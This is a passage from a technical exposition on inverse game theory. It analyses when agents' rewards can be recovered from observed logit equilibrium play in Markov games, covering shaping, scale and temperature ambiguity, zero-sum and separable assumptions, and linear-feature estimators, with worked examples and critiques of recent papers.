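r_i(s,a,b) = [λ_i log π_i(a|s) + V_i(s) − γ Σ_s' P̄_i(s'|s,a) V_i(s') − Σ_b'≠b π_-i(b'|s) r_i(s,a,b')] / π_-i(b|s).

A reward is feasible if and only if it has this form for some V_i and some choice of rewards against the other B − 1 joint actions. V_i contributes M free numbers and the other rewards contribute MA(B − 1), which gives the same total as before.

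In the preprint, Freihaut and Ramponi argue that this rules out distortions like those in the table. Their example is a stag hunt in which hunter 1 goes for the stag with probability 0.78 and hunter 2 with probability 0.89. They give λ as 0.5 for hunter 1 and 1 for hunter 2. Given hunter 2's policy, the stag is worth 0.89 × 3 − 0.11 × 1 = 2.56 more to hunter 1 than hares. The log-odds of 0.78 are 1.27, about half as much, so hunter 1's temperature must be 2. So λ is an inverse temperature in this example, although it is a temperature elsewhere in the preprint.

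Let x be a hunter's gain from choosing the stag when the other also does, and y the gain when the other goes for hares. The true values are x = 3 and y = −1. With the preprint's figures, the two hunters' equations are

0.89x + 0.11y = 2.58,

0.78x + 0.22y = 2.14.

The solution is x = 3.02 and y = −0.98, which matches the true game up to rounding. (The preprint works with the opposite differences, hare minus stag, and reports the first as 3 when it should be −3.)

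This calculation works because it assumes that both hunters have the same payoffs, which leaves two unknowns for two equations. The hunters must also have different temperatures. With equal temperatures, they would choose the stag equally often in a symmetric equilibrium, and the two equations would be the same.

If the hunters' payoffs may differ, each hunter has its own x and y but only one equation to determine them. Hunter 1 might gain 2.58 from choosing the stag whatever hunter 2 does, so that the stag is always the better choice, as in the first alternative above. Or x could be −1 for both hunters, with y about 32 for hunter 1 and 13 for hunter 2. Each hunter then wants to do the opposite of the other, and the only pure Nash equilibria are the two in which one chooses the stag and the other doesn't. All of these games produce the same observed logit behaviour.

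In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, Freihaut and Ramponi inferred rewards from Nash play and from logit play in the mismatch game above, over 10,000 repetitions. Rewards inferred from logit play created no new pure equilibria and correlated more strongly with the true rewards. The example of the hunters who want to split up shows that logit play does not guarantee these results, so they must depend partly on which feasible reward the algorithm picks.

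Still, gains of 32 and 13 are much larger than any in the true game. A reward against a rare action has little weight in the average, so it must be very large to offset an error elsewhere. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between −R and R, and the others take joint action b with probability p, then r_i(s,a,b) is within 2R(1 − p) of the averaged reward. One equilibrium can therefore provide substantial information about rewards against the others' common actions, once V_i is fixed, but it provides little information about rewards against their rare ones.

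### How estimation errors grow

In practice, the observer has estimates of the policies and the transition law, and can only find rewards that fit the estimates. Freihaut and Ramponi measure how far this shifts the feasible set. They take a reward that fits the true policies and look for one nearby that fits the estimated policies, keeping V_i and the rewards against all joint actions except b unchanged. Only r_i(s,a,b) then has to adjust. Writing hats for estimates, the inversion gives the adjustment exactly:

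r̂_i(s,a,b) − r_i(s,a,b) = [e(s,a) + Σ_b' (π_-i(b'|s) − π̂_-i(b'|s)) r_i(s,a,b')] / π̂_-i(b|s),

where e(s,a) is the error in the right side of the inversion. If the others take b 1% of the time, an error of 0.01 in the numerator becomes an error of 1 in the reward.

The numerator is also sensitive to rare actions, because it contains the logarithm of agent i's own policy. Estimating a probability of 0.01 as 0.02 changes λ_i log π_i(a|s) by 0.69λ_i. Low temperatures make rare actions much rarer. If an action is worth 5 less than the best one, an agent with λ_i = 1 takes it less than 1% of the time, and an agent with λ_i = 0.5 takes it less than once in 20,000 choices. High temperatures instead magnify estimation errors, because the observer multiplies every error in the estimated log-odds by λ_i.

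Freihaut and Ramponi bound the error with three terms, for mistakes in the agent's own log-probabilities, in the transition law and in the others' policies. They multiply the sum by 1/(π_-i(b|s) π̂_-i(b|s)), which gives a looser bound than the single division above. Their derivation also omits the distortion that a mistake in the others' policies causes in the averaged transition law, even when the observer knows P exactly. They account for this in a separate result on estimating that law.

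They then ask how many samples an observer needs if it can request a draw of the next state and the agents' actions wherever it likes, and spreads its requests evenly. The aim is that equilibria of the inferred games should be nearly equilibria of games that fit the true policies, and the reverse, so that no agent could gain more than ε by deviating, entropy bonus included. For two agents, rewards of size at most R and action probabilities of at least Δ, their claimed number of samples is of the order of

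γ²R²MAB / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴),

ignoring logarithms. Halving the smallest action probability multiplies this number by 16. For a pure Nash equilibrium their bound has no Δ, because seeing each state once is enough to learn a pure policy. The Nash feasible set is thus easier to estimate, although it contains less information about the rewards.

The proof for logit play has a gap. One step bounds 1/(π_-i(b|s) π̂_-i(b|s)) by a quantity that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but this expression is always at least one. The formula also gives zero when γ = 0, but the observer must still estimate the policies in a one-shot game. The fourth power of Δ is still plausible. Dividing by the others' probability contributes one factor of 1/Δ to the error, and the logarithm of the agent's own probability can contribute another. The required sample grows with the square of their product, 1/Δ².

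### Whose entropy counts

All these results assume that each agent's value includes its own entropy bonus but not the other agents'. Freihaut and Ramponi use the same convention. In the regularized zero-sum games of Liao and colleagues, a player's value also subtracts the opponent's entropy, which changes the inferred reward.

Suppose that agent i receives λH(π_i(·|s)) for its own entropy and pays λH(π_-i(·|s)) for the opponent's, with H as the entropy of a policy in state s. The agent cannot affect the payment in the current state, so its soft value becomes

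V_i(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_i(s,a)/λ) − λH(π_-i(·|s)).

The logit rule still compares Q_i across actions. Solving for the averaged reward as before gives

r̄_i(s,a) = λ log π_i(a|s) + V_i(s) + λH(π_-i(·|s)) − γ Σ_s' P̄_i(s'|s,a) V_i(s').

For the same policies and V_i, the inferred reward is larger by λH(π_-i(·|s)). Under this convention, the agent has a reason to avoid states where the opponent is unpredictable. If the agent does not avoid them, the observer has to conclude that something about those states offsets the opponent's unpredictability.

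For example, take the driver who chooses between North and South, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and add a second driver whose actions do not affect where the first one goes. The second driver picks one of two streets at random in North, which has entropy log 2, or about 0.69, and almost always picks the same street in South. The first driver goes to each district half the time. If only the first driver's own entropy counts, a reward of zero everywhere explains this even split. If the second driver's entropy counts against the first, a reward of zero would make the first driver choose South 59% of the time. The observer must then infer an extra reward of 0.69 for each date in North to explain the even split.

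A different choice of V_i would remove the extra term only if the term were itself a form of shaping. That would require a function h with

h(s) − γ Σ_s' P̄_i(s'|s,a) h(s') = λH(π_-i(·|s))

for every action a. The right side does not depend on a, so the expected value of h in the next state would have to be the same whichever action the agent took. This happens when the opponent is equally unpredictable in every state, since h can then be constant, and when the agent's actions do not affect the next state. In most other games no such h exists, and no averaged reward fits the behaviour under both conventions.

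The observed policies cannot determine which convention is right, because each fits them perfectly. The private-shock model supports counting only the agent's own entropy, because the other agents' shocks are not part of its payoff.

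## Reward changes that leave every response unchanged: shaping, constants and scale

One observed equilibrium leaves M + MA(B − 1) numbers in agent i's reward undetermined. Some of these, such as the party guest's attitude to company, would affect agent i's behaviour if the other agents behaved differently. Other reward changes leave agent i's behaviour the same whatever the other agents do.

A change of this lasting kind leaves agent i's logit response to every opponent policy the same. If every agent's reward changes only in this way, the game keeps the same set of logit QREs, because these depend only on how the agents respond to each other.

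### A separate potential for each agent

Give each agent its own function h_i of the state, and replace its reward with

r'_i(s,a,b) = r_i(s,a,b) + h_i(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) h_i(s').

Now fix any opponent policy π_-i. Averaging over the others' actions gives

r̄'_i(s,a) = r̄_i(s,a) + h_i(s) − γ Σ_s' P̄_i(s'|s,a) h_i(s').

The reward and transition law that agent i faces are averages over the other agents' actions, with the same weights, π_-i(b|s). The added term is therefore a shaping term in agent i's single-agent problem, whichever policy the others follow.

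As in the single-agent case, such a term raises the soft value and every action value in state s by h_i(s). This shift cancels from the choice probabilities, so agent i responds to π_-i exactly as before. The proof does not depend on the other agents' rewards, so each agent can have a different potential.

Adding a constant c to all of an agent's rewards is the special case of shaping where h_i = c/(1 − γ) in every state. An observer therefore can't tell from play whether an agent gains or loses from the game as a whole, unless the agent can leave and the observer knows what leaving is worth to it.

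This proof requires the shaping term to depend on the joint action. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) study agents whose intrinsic rewards depend only on the state and their own action. They prove that one logit QRE identifies these rewards up to shaping if the observer knows the temperature and how much weight each agent puts on the others' rewards. Their shaping term uses the transition law averaged over the other agents' observed policies. If those policies change, the average no longer matches them, and the agent's behaviour can reveal the term.

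For example, suppose the driver with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 chooses between North and South, and a traffic officer decides at each date whether to open the road to North. A driver who chooses North while the road is closed ends up in South. The driver's true reward is zero everywhere, so the driver picks each district half the time. Let h(South) = 0 and h(North) = 2.20, and suppose the officer opens the road half the time. The averaged shaping term then adds 2.20 to the reward at each date in North and subtracts 0.55 for choosing North, which cancels the expected discounted gain from reaching North. If the officer starts opening the road every time, the term still subtracts 0.55, but the discounted gain from choosing North rises to 1.10, so a driver with this shaped reward would choose North 63% of the time. The joint-action version of the term subtracts 1.10 for choosing North when the road is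 open and nothing when it is closed, so a driver with that reward picks each district half the time whatever the officer does.

Liu and Lin prove that under a single transition law, no collection of opponent policies can determine the M numbers in h_i when the reward is otherwise unrestricted. In their two-state example, one opponent policy leaves six numbers undetermined, while three suitable policies leave only the two values of h_i undetermined.

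### Equilibria survive shaping, but learning may not

The earlier results on shaping in games concern Nash equilibria and were meant to speed up learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to an agent's reward when the state changes from s to s', so their Φ is −h. As with a single agent, the added rewards along any path sum to a number fixed by the starting state. They therefore don't change how the agent's policies compare, and the Nash equilibria stay the same. The argument also covers logit play, because the entropy bonus depends on the policy, not the reward.

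*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proves a converse. If a term F(s,s') does not have the shaping form, adding it changes a Nash equilibrium in some game. In the paper's example, player 1 can go straight to a final state or take a detour through another state. Suppose F adds Δ more in total along the detour than along the direct route, where Δ is positive. Suppose also that the original game gives a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. Player 1 then takes the direct route without F and the detour with it. A shaping term adds the same total along both routes, so Δ would be zero.

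The other players have no influence in this example, so the converse is the single-agent result of Ng, Harada and Russell. It shows that no other F(s,s') is safe in every game, though other reward changes can still have no effect in a particular game. Lu and colleagues do not consider terms that depend on the other agents' actions.

*ARMS* (2026), on automatic reward shaping for teams of learning agents, applies the same reasoning to a different class of reward changes in deterministic games. A change that preserves each agent's set of best responses to every fixed opponent policy also preserves the Nash equilibria. Preserving the best responses does not guarantee that logit play stays the same. Doubling every reward at a fixed temperature leaves the best actions unchanged, but in a one-shot game where the other agents keep their policies, it doubles the log-odds between actions.

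Shaping can affect which equilibrium learning agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe route with a reward of 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the two agents receive 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Two agents using Q-learning, a method that updates estimated action values after each step, reached the best outcome 72% of the time without shaping. With a potential that favoured matching, they reached it 100% of the time. With a potential that favoured mismatching, they never reached it and settled on the safe route. They learned to mismatch only when the added rewards did not have the shaping form.

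An observer who doesn't know a Q-learning agent's initial estimates can't infer the potential from a record of its learning, just as they can't infer it from equilibrium play. Devlin and Kudenko also prove that a Q-learning agent with shaping behaves exactly like one without it whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s).

### What zero-sum and shared rewards rule out

If the observer knows that two agents' rewards sum to zero, only some pairs of potentials are possible. Let H = h_1 + h_2. The shaped rewards also sum to zero only if

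H(s) = γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) H(s')

for every state and joint action. The right side is at most γ times the largest absolute value of H. Since γ < 1, this is possible in every state only if H is zero, so h_2 = −h_1. The same argument applied to h_1 − h_2 shows that agents with a shared reward must have the same potential.

Either restriction reduces the 2M free numbers in two agents' potentials to M. With N agents, M(N − 1) remain if rewards sum to zero, and M remain if all agents share one reward. Neither restriction determines the constants. In a zero-sum game, adding c to every reward of player 1 and subtracting c from every reward of player 2 doesn't change either player's responses, so an observer can't tell from play alone which player the game favours.

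### Rewards that depend only on what the others do

In a one-shot game, suppose agent i also receives an amount g(b) that depends only on the others' joint action b. This adds the same amount, Σ_b π_-i(b) g(b), to the expected reward of each of agent i's actions, so its response to every opponent policy stays the same. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) calls this part of a player's payoff nonstrategic. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) uses the term "strategically equivalent" for games that differ only by such terms.

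In a one-shot game, agent i's AB rewards are therefore determined only up to B numbers, however many opponent policies the observer sees. The kind of game can depend on these numbers. Suppose two players each choose whether to give. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and changes the other player's payoff by x. Whether a player receives x depends only on the other's action, so x has no effect on the player's own choice. At λ = 1, each player gives 27% of the time for any value of x.

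| Effect on the receiver, x | Payoffs if both give | Payoffs if only player 1 gives | Kind of game | How often player 1 gives, one-shot | How often player 1 gives, when player 2 reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | 27% | 65% |
| 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | Zero-sum | 27% | 39% |
| −1 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | Shared reward | 27% | 18% |

The three games have different stakes for cooperation, but one-shot play against any given opponent policy is the same in all three. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) note more generally in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that the rewards that fit observed play do not always determine whether a game is cooperative or zero-sum.

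In a Markov game, a term that depends only on the state and the others' actions usually does affect behaviour. Averaging it over the opponent policy gives

ḡ_i(s) = Σ_b π_-i(b|s) g_i(s,b),

which is a reward for being in state s. Agent i can't change what the others do now, but it may be able to influence which state comes next. The last column of the table shows this for player 1 when the giving game repeats with γ = 0.9. The state records whether player 1 gave last time, and player 2 gives 80% of the time if it did and 20% if it did not. Having given is then worth 0.6x more at the next date, so player 1's log-odds of giving are −1 + 0.9 × 0.6x. An observer who knows the cost of giving and the temperature can now work out x.

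An exception occurs when the average ḡ_i(s) is the same number c in every state. The term then adds c to agent i's averaged reward whatever the agent does, so its soft value rises by c/(1 − γ) in every state and its policy stays the same. In the giving game, this happens if player 2 gives equally often in both states. It also happens if a gift is worth x to player 1 after player 1 has given and 4x after it has not, because both averages are then 0.8x. Player 1 would again give 27% of the time for any x.

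For one opponent policy, the M averages are equal if the MB numbers g_i(s,b) satisfy M − 1 equations, so a large family of such terms exists. Liu and Lin note that changing the transition law does not reveal them, since a reward with the same average in every state gives the agent no reason to prefer one future state to another. Changing the opponent policy usually reveals them. Unless g_i(s,b) is the same for all b in a state, the opponents can change that state's average, and no other, by changing their behaviour only there. The only terms whose averages stay equal across states under every opponent policy are therefore constants.

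Opponent-only terms also have no effect in a Markov game if agent i's action never influences the next state. Each decision is then like a one-shot game for agent i, so no function g_i(s,b) can be determined, whatever the others do.

### Scale and temperature

As with a single agent, multiplying agent i's rewards and temperature by the same positive number k_i does not change its choice probabilities, because its action values and soft value are multiplied by k_i too. This holds for every opponent policy, transition law and discount factor, so observing more environments can't determine the scale of its rewards.

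Each agent has its own k_i. In the matching game, a player with a prize of 1 and a temperature of 0.25 responds exactly like one with a prize of 4 and a temperature of 1, so an observer can't tell whether one player cares more about the prize than the other or is less noisy. Summing the inferred rewards to judge which outcome is best for the group is therefore meaningless unless something else puts them in common units.

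Estimates of altruism have the same problem. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, an agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus a weight times the average intrinsic reward of the others. With two agents, we can double agent 2's intrinsic reward and temperature, halve the weight agent 1 puts on agent 2's reward, and double the weight agent 2 puts on agent 1's. Agent 1's total reward then stays the same, and agent 2's total reward and temperature both double, so neither agent's behaviour changes. But agent 1 now appears half as altruistic and agent 2 twice as altruistic.

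Villin and Dimitrakakis rule this out by assuming that all agents have the same temperature, and they propose putting a prior on that temperature when it is unknown. The probability of the observed choices depends only on the ratio of rewards to temperature, so the data can't correct a prior that has the overall scale wrong.

Knowing that a game is zero-sum or that its rewards are shared forces k_1 = k_2, but this does not determine even the ratio of the two temperatures. In a one-shot zero-sum game, the table

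r_1(a,b) = λ_1 log π_1(a) − λ_2 log π_2(b)

makes the observed policies a logit QRE for any positive λ_1 and λ_2. Each player's own term gives the right log-odds, and the other term depends only on the opponent's action. The observer needs some further restriction on the rewards to learn which player is noisier.

To determine the scale, the observer has to know the size of some part of the agent's reward. If the reward is linear in money, a one-off payment of t for an action raises that action's log-odds by t/λ_i, provided the payment doesn't affect the other agents' behaviour or the future. The observer can then calculate each agent's temperature in units of money and compare agents' rewards in those units, although a given sum may matter more to one agent than to another.

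### Estimating the reward and temperature together

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates both quantities for two-player zero-sum games in which the players have the same unknown temperature λ. In the one-shot version, player 1's payoff is φ(a,b)ᵀθ, where φ is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown vector of weights. Choose a reference action for each player. The log-odds equations for both players' other actions then form the system

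Xθ = λy.

Each row of X is the difference in features between an action and the reference action, averaged over the other player's observed policy, with signs reversed for player 2. The vector y contains the corresponding log-odds. There are A + B − 2 equations in d + 1 unknowns. The equations are linear in θ and λ because X and y come from observed play, although *Blind Inverse Game Theory* calls the system bilinear. If (θ,λ) is a solution, so is (kθ,kλ) for every k > 0.

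To choose one of these solutions, the method fixes ‖θ‖, the length of the weight vector, at a known number C, so the scale of the reward is assumed rather than estimated. The estimator finds the ratio θ/λ by least squares, sets λ to C divided by the length of that ratio, and multiplies the ratio by λ to get θ.

The main identification theorem states that θ and λ are unique if and only if X has rank d and play is not uniform, meaning that y is not zero. The rank condition ensures that no two weight vectors give the same Xθ. It also implies the second condition, because a nonzero weight vector then can't give Xθ = 0. The rank condition requires d ≤ A + B − 2. A payoff table with no restrictions has d = AB, which is always too many, so θ and λ can be unique only when a shorter list of features describes the payoffs. If the rank condition fails, the method can still construct a set that contains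 all the fitting pairs with high probability, given a known upper limit on the temperature.

The experiments used simulated games. The results below are for games with ten actions per player, five features, λ = 2 and ‖θ‖ = 1. They are based on 10,000 samples and averaged over 50 trials.

| Method | What it knows or assumes about scale | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Blind estimation | True length of θ | 0.124 |
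| Standard estimation | True temperature, 2 | 0.140 |
| Standard estimation | Wrong temperature, 1 | 0.503 |
| Standard estimation | Wrong temperature, 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors are close to those expected from the scale ambiguity. Assuming half the true temperature halves the estimated weights, which puts them 0.5 away from a true vector of length 1, and assuming double the temperature puts them 1 away. The experiment shows that a wrong temperature causes large errors, but it does not show that the blind method works when the scale is unknown, because that method used the correct length of θ, just as the best standard version used the correct temperature. With half the true length, its error would also have been about 0.5.

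A separate test confirms this in games with 20 actions per player, eight features, λ = 2 and a true length of 5. The assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed length, so it should range from about 0.2 to about 20. The direction of θ stayed accurate throughout. An observer can therefore infer the relative importance of the features from play when the rank condition holds, even if the assumed scale is wrong.

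The theory predicts that errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, which is a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot, and the measured slopes were close to this. In one-shot games they were −0.49 for θ and −0.48 for λ. In simulated Markov games with eight states, five actions per player and γ = 0.9, they were −0.52 for the rewards and −0.54 for the temperature. Estimating the transition law from the same data, instead of knowing it, barely changed the error in the rewards.

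For Markov games, the method assumes that the action values Q(s,a,b), rather than the rewards, are linear in known features. It stacks the log-odds equations from all states, estimates θ and λ as before, and then calculates the soft values and the rewards. The method now requires the length of the weight vector in Q to be known. These weights depend on future rewards and entropy bonuses as well as current rewards, so an observer is less likely to know their length in advance.

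The assumption about Q also removes the shaping ambiguity. Shaping adds a function h(s) to Q(s,a,b), which cancels when the observer takes differences between actions. If the features could represent any nonzero function of the state alone, even a constant, some nonzero weight vector θ would satisfy Xθ = 0 and the rank condition would fail. So when the condition holds, the choice of features has already fixed the potential. If the true Q contains a part that depends only on the state, the method will fit the observed play perfectly but infer the wrong rewards.

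## Zero-sum, separable and linear rewards

One observed equilibrium leaves most of the rewards undetermined unless the observer assumes something about their form. The observer might assume that the rewards are zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), separable (each player's action adds its own amount to the reward), or linear in a small number of features. Each assumption narrows the set of rewards that fit the observed play, but can lead to wrong rewards if it is false.

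### One payoff table for two players

In a one-shot zero-sum game, player 1 receives r(a,b) and player 2 receives −r(a,b), so both players' choices carry information about the same table. Write p(a) and q(b) for their policies and choose reference actions a₀ and b₀. If the observer knows the temperatures, the logit rule gives

Σ_b q(b) [r(a,b) − r(a₀,b)] = λ_1 log(p(a)/p(a₀)),

Σ_a p(a) [r(a,b) − r(a,b₀)] = −λ_2 log(q(b)/q(b₀)).

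Player 1 supplies A − 1 equations and player 2 supplies B − 1, but the payoff table has AB entries. With ten actions each, there are 18 equations for 100 payoffs.

To see what stays free, suppose that two tables both fit, and let D(a,b) be the difference between them. Subtracting their equations shows that Σ_b q(b)D(a,b) is the same for every a, and that Σ_a p(a)D(a,b) is the same for every b. Both sums equal the average of D over all joint actions, so they are the same number, c. Therefore D = c + E, where every row of E averages to zero with weights q and every column averages to zero with weights p. We can choose E freely in A − 1 rows and B − 1 columns, and these conditions then determine the last row and column. The number of free directions is

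(A − 1)(B − 1) + 1,

which equals AB − (A + B − 2). In the game with ten actions each, this is 82. The count is the same for two partners with a shared reward, because only the signs in player 2's equations change.

In a zero-sum Markov game, the count of free numbers is M times as large. M of them are the values of the shaping potential, which must be opposite for the two players. The other M(A − 1)(B − 1) come from a separate table E for each state.

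### Three zero-sum games with the same play

Suppose each player has two actions and a temperature of 1, and each chooses its first action 75% of the time. Each player's log-odds are then log 3, or 1.10. Apart from an added constant, the tables that fit are

r = [0, 1.10; −1.10, 0] + t [1, −3; −3, 9],

where rows are player 1's actions, columns are player 2's, and t is any number. Each row and column of the second matrix averages to zero when its first entry has weight 0.75 and its second has weight 0.25.

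| Payoff to player 1 | t = −1 | t = 0 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose first | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 first, player 2 second | 4.10 | 1.10 | −1.90 |
| Player 1 second, player 2 first | 1.90 | −1.10 | −4.10 |
| Both choose second | −9 | 0 | 9 |
| Player 1's best action | The opposite of player 2's | Always the first | The same as player 2's |
| Player 1 chooses first, player 2 at 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
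| Player 1 chooses first, player 2 at 50% | 99% | 75% | 5% |

So even an observer who knows the game is zero-sum cannot tell from play at one equilibrium whether player 1 wants to match player 2, wants to avoid matching, or doesn't care.

An observer also can't tell from a single equilibrium that the zero-sum assumption is wrong, because, as shown earlier, every pair of policies fits some zero-sum table. In the matching game at λ = 0.25, for example, both players receive 1 for choosing the same action, and in one equilibrium each chooses the first action 98% of the time. A zero-sum game in which each player's first action gains it 0.96 at the other's expense fits these policies perfectly, so an observer who assumes zero-sum payoffs would mistake cooperation for conflict.

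Liao and colleagues propose applying their zero-sum method to pricing by competing firms, including algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Firms that both profit from high prices have a common interest, which a zero-sum model rules out. Their cybersecurity example fits better, although an attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss.

### Separable rewards

The game with t = 0 is separable, which means that its payoff is the sum of a term for player 1's action and a term for player 2's. In a Markov game, a separable reward has the form

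r(s,a,b) = u(s,a) + w(s,b).

In their February 2025 preprint, Freihaut and Ramponi study zero-sum games with rewards of this kind. They use player 2's equations to eliminate w, which leaves a linear system for the A values of u in each state. The system's matrix, which is the identity minus a matrix whose rows all equal player 1's policy, has rank A − 1 because adding the same number to every u(s,a) in a state has no effect. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that the reward is identifiable up to an additive constant.

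This is correct for one-shot games, but in a Markov game the right side of the system also contains the unknown soft values. A separable reward has M(A + B − 1) free entries, because in each state a constant can move between u and w without changing their sum. The two policies give M(A + B − 2) equations, so at least M numbers remain free, one per state. The count is exactly M, because each choice of player 1's soft value gives one separable zero-sum reward that fits the policies.

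The driver who chooses between North and South is a counterexample to the claim that play determines the reward up to a single constant. We can add a second player whose reward is the negative of the driver's and whose two actions affect nothing. Reward A, which gives 1.10 for choosing North, and reward B, which gives 2.20 for being there, are then both zero-sum and separable. Under either reward, the driver chooses North 75% of the time and the second player chooses each action half the time, but the two rewards do not differ by a constant. Freihaut and Ramponi compare their result with the single-agent results of Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues, but those results need a second environment to narrow the ambiguity to one constant.

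The table compares the assumptions for two players with ten states and five actions each, whose policies supply 80 equations.

| Assumption about the two players' rewards | Unknown rewards | Numbers left free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 420 |
| Zero-sum | 250 | 170 |
| Separable, with separate rewards for each player | 180 | 100 |
| Separable and zero-sum | 90 | 10 |

Separability removes so many unknowns because it rules out most strategic interaction. A player's immediate gain from choosing one action over another can't depend on what the other player does. Of the four party guests with the same weekly record, only the one who is indifferent to company has a separable reward. In a one-shot game with separable rewards, each player's policy is the same whatever the opponent's policy is. In a Markov game, the players can still influence each other's choices through the next state.

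The ten numbers in the last row can also affect predictions. Shaping subtracts γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b)h(s'), which is usually not the sum of an own-action term and an opponent-action term. When it isn't, choosing a different soft value and requiring the reward to be separable gives a reward that is not a shaped version of the true one. That reward fits the observed equilibrium, but a player with it may respond differently once the opponent's policy changes.

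### Linear features in a one-shot game

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* uses a more flexible linear model, r(a,b) = φ(a,b)ᵀθ, in which the observer has to find d feature weights instead of AB payoffs. Liao and colleagues use this model for zero-sum games in which both players have the same temperature λ, but they assume the observer knows λ.

The log-odds equations again form a linear system, Xθ = y, with the known temperature now included in y. Liao and colleagues prove that θ is unique if and only if X has rank d.

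The rank depends on the observed policies as well as the features. Suppose that each player has two actions, and let θ_1 be player 1's reward for choosing its first action and θ_2 its reward for a match. With p and q as the players' probabilities of choosing their first actions, the equations are

θ_1 + (2q − 1)θ_2 = λ log(p/(1 − p)),

(2p − 1)θ_2 = −λ log(q/(1 − q)).

If player 1 mixes evenly, the coefficients of the second equation are zero and the rank condition fails. This happens when θ_1 = 0, since both players then mix evenly whatever the stakes. If θ_1 is not zero, play is uneven and identifies both weights.

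At p = q = 0.75 and λ = 1, the solution is θ_1 = 2.20 and θ_2 = −2.20, which is the game above with t = −0.27. If the features are instead an indicator for each player's first action, the solution is the separable game with t = 0. Both models satisfy the rank condition and fit perfectly, so each has a unique solution, but the solutions differ on whether player 1's preference between actions depends on what player 2 does.

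When d is smaller than A + B − 2, the observer has more equations than weights. Most pairs of policies then violate the equations for every θ, so enough data can show that the model is wrong. The model could still fit by accident or with the wrong features.

The same approach works without the zero-sum assumption, although Liao and colleagues list general-sum games as future work. Each player then has its own weights, and only that player's log-odds constrain them, so a one-shot game can determine at most A − 1 weights for player 1 and B − 1 for player 2.

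### Estimates and confidence sets

With a sample of N joint actions, Liao and colleagues count how often each player chose each action, put these frequencies into X and y, and find θ by least squares. When the rank condition holds, they bound the sum of squared errors in the payoff table, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

(A² + B² + (A + B) log(1/δ)) / N.

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The constant includes a factor of one over the square of the smallest action probability, which appears in the proof but not in the final formula. With A actions, the smallest probability is at most 1/A, so this factor grows at least as fast as A². The constant also depends on how close X is to losing rank.

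When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues report a set of weights instead of a single estimate. The set contains every θ whose length is below a chosen limit and for which ‖X̂θ − ŷ‖² ≤ κ, where hats mark estimates. The tolerance κ shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With a suitable κ, the set contains, with high probability, all the weights that fit the true policies. The Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the set of weights that fit the true policies, which is the furthest that any point in either set lies from the other set, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The theoretical formula for κ requires the smallest true action probability, which an observer would have to estimate. Liao and colleagues used κ = 1,000/N in their simulations.

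An observer who needs a single answer can choose the shortest θ that fits. In the ICML 2025 version of the paper, the error in estimating this θ is at most of order (A + B)/√N, while the extended 2026 version gives a weaker bound of order (A² + B²)/√N. Both bounds require the rows of X to be linearly independent. But the shortest θ need not be close to the true θ. In the two-by-two example with a separate weight for each payoff, it always gives the game with t = 0, even if player 1 wants to match player 2.

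Simulations show the difference between recovering payoffs and recovering behaviour. Liao and colleagues used a temperature of 2 and samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 joint actions, and repeated each sample size 100 times. In a game with four actions for player 1, six for player 2 and two features, the eight equations determined both weights. The errors in θ and the payoffs fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

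The rank condition failed in a game with six actions per player and six features. Ten equations can be enough to determine six weights, so the failure came from the particular features, not their number. The estimated weights and payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium of the estimated game still converged to the observed play, so checking only predicted behaviour in the same game would not have revealed the error.

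### Linear features in a Markov game

In a Markov game, the observer must also solve for the soft values. If agent i's reward is φ(s,a,b)ᵀω, inverting one equilibrium gives MA equations that are linear in the d weights ω and the M soft values V_i. The weights and soft values are unique if the coefficient matrix has rank d + M. The game need not be zero-sum.

The inferred reward still depends on which features the model includes. If the only feature in the driver example is choosing North, the unique solution is a reward of 1.10 for that choice. If the only feature is being in North, the unique solution is a reward of 2.20 for each date spent there. If the model includes both features, the observer can't separate their rewards.

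Liao and colleagues take a different route, for zero-sum games that last T steps and have separate rewards and transition laws at each step. They assume that transitions are linear in the same features as rewards:

r_t(s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)ᵀω_t,

P_t(s'|s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)ᵀz_t(s').

The expected value of the next state is then also linear in the features, so the action values have the linear form Q_t(s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)ᵀθ_t, where θ_t = ω_t + γ Σ_s' z_t(s')V_{t+1}(s'). At each step, the players' log-odds in all M states give M(A + B − 2) linear equations for θ_t.

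The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards:

1. It estimates both players' policies in each state from their action frequencies.
2. It finds the weights θ_t that approximately solve the log-odds equations, which gives Q_t.
3. It calculates V_t(s) by averaging Q_t over both policies, adding λ times player 1's entropy and subtracting λ times player 2's.
4. It predicts V_{t+1} at the next state from the current features, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients).
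5. It subtracts γ times this prediction from Q_t to get r_t.

The last step has no continuation value, so the reward there is Q_T. When several weight vectors fit, the algorithm repeats the calculation for each and returns a set of rewards.

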